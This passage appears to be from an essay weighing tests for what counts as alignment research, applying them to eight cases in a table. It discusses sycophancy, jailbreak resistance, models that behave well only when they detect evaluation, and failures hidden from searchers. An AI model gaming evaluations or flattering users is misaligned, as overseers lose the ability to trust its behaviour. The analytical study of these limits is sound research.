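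In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet had been optimising for this audit, so the two versions could differ more on faults that the audit doesn't cover.

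Chen and colleagues picked faults that people already knew how to measure, and without a measure an agent has no score to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks where neither people nor agents would notice a systematic error. Researchers could then believe they had aligned a system when they hadn't. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't count against this argument, because it left such tasks out.

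### Eight cases under five tests

The table below applies the criterion and the four other tests to the same eight cases. "Yes" under the criterion means only that the criterion doesn't exclude the project. The entries are judgements, and several would change if a team did the work differently.

| Case | Criterion: can outperform overseers | Generality | Independence from capability | Unobserved behaviour | Ngo's definition |
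|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, doctors' labels | No | No | No | No | No |
| Medical advice, lay feedback | Yes | Yes | Depends on the measure | No | Weakly |
| Go | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Machine-checked proofs | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Refusing harmful requests | No | Partly | Yes | No | Weakly |
| Reducing flattery | No | Partly | Yes | No | Weakly |
| Making rare failures rarer | No | Partly | Probably | Partly | Partly |
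| Agents that fix known failures | No | Partly | Probably | Weakly | Weakly |

The tests agree only about the clinic whose doctors can judge every reply. If people who know no medicine replace the doctors, the project meets the criterion, and it passes the generality test as long as the team's method would work equally well for tax law. Whether it passes the test of independence from capability depends on what the team measures. Medical exam questions are among the 12 benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used to define capability, so a rise in medical accuracy looks like a rise in capability. The gap between the lay-trained and doctor-trained copies in a sandwiching experiment is a better measure, because both copies start with the same abilities. The project does little to meet the other two tests, because a model can know more than its trainers without hiding anything, and the team is trying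 to improve typical replies and may not learn how the model produces them.

Go and machine-checked proofs pass only under the criterion, which is based on the difference in ability between model and overseer. The other tests are based on what the work achieves or how people do it, and here a program supplies the training signal and the model gets better at Go or mathematics. Proofs about the AI system itself would do better. Ngo mentions formally proving that a model is safe as a more principled way to deal with worst-case behaviour than searching for failures, but adds that even stating the interesting properties formally would take significant breakthroughs. A project that proved a model safe would be a strong candidate under the last two tests, but under the criterion it would be no different from a proof about prime numbers.

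The criterion excludes training a model to refuse to help with a crime, because people can usually recognise such a request. The independence test counts this training as alignment work, along with training against flattery. adamk and colleagues report that resistance to jailbreaks isn't strongly correlated with capability, and that sycophancy gets worse as capability rises, so a company can't expect larger models to solve either problem. The criterion excludes training against flattery only if the raters know the truth. If they share the patient's belief in cranberry juice, a model that knows better can outperform them, and the criterion counts the same project as alignment work.

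Both get "partly" for generality because the outcome depends on the training. A model may learn to refuse one disguised request and comply with the next, as the agents' failure to generalise from a single benchmark suggests. We learn little from either project about a model that behaves well only to pass the test. They score weakly on Ngo's definition because most such training changes behaviour without explaining it. Some of the agents' methods against jailbreaks are exceptions, because they edited a direction in the model's internal activity that governs refusal, which builds on research into how models represent refusal.

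Redwood's attempt to make injuries in stories rarer fails the criterion because any reader can spot an injury. It fits half of Ngo's definition, since the team cared about the worst case but worked on outputs, not the cognition behind them. Ngo also warns that a search for failures finds only what the searchers are capable of finding. This limit is also why the project gets "partly" for unobserved behaviour. Searching can expose failures that the right story will provoke, but not those that occur only when the model predicts with high confidence that nobody is searching.

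The research agents fail the criterion because people had already defined the faults and could recognise them in the small models' answers. The criterion is about the model in training, and nobody fine-tuned the agents in this experiment, so whether they outperformed human researchers is irrelevant. The trial with Sonnet and Opus comes closer because the overseer was the less capable model, but the faults being corrected were also already known.

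The answer under independence is "probably" because Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but not methods that raised them. Some of the gain in safety could have come with a gain in capability. On the larger models and on Opus, they also rejected methods that made a model more likely to notice that it was being evaluated. That guards against the case in which $d$ rises and $q$ stays the same, but a model that already recognised most tests could still pass without behaving any better outside them.
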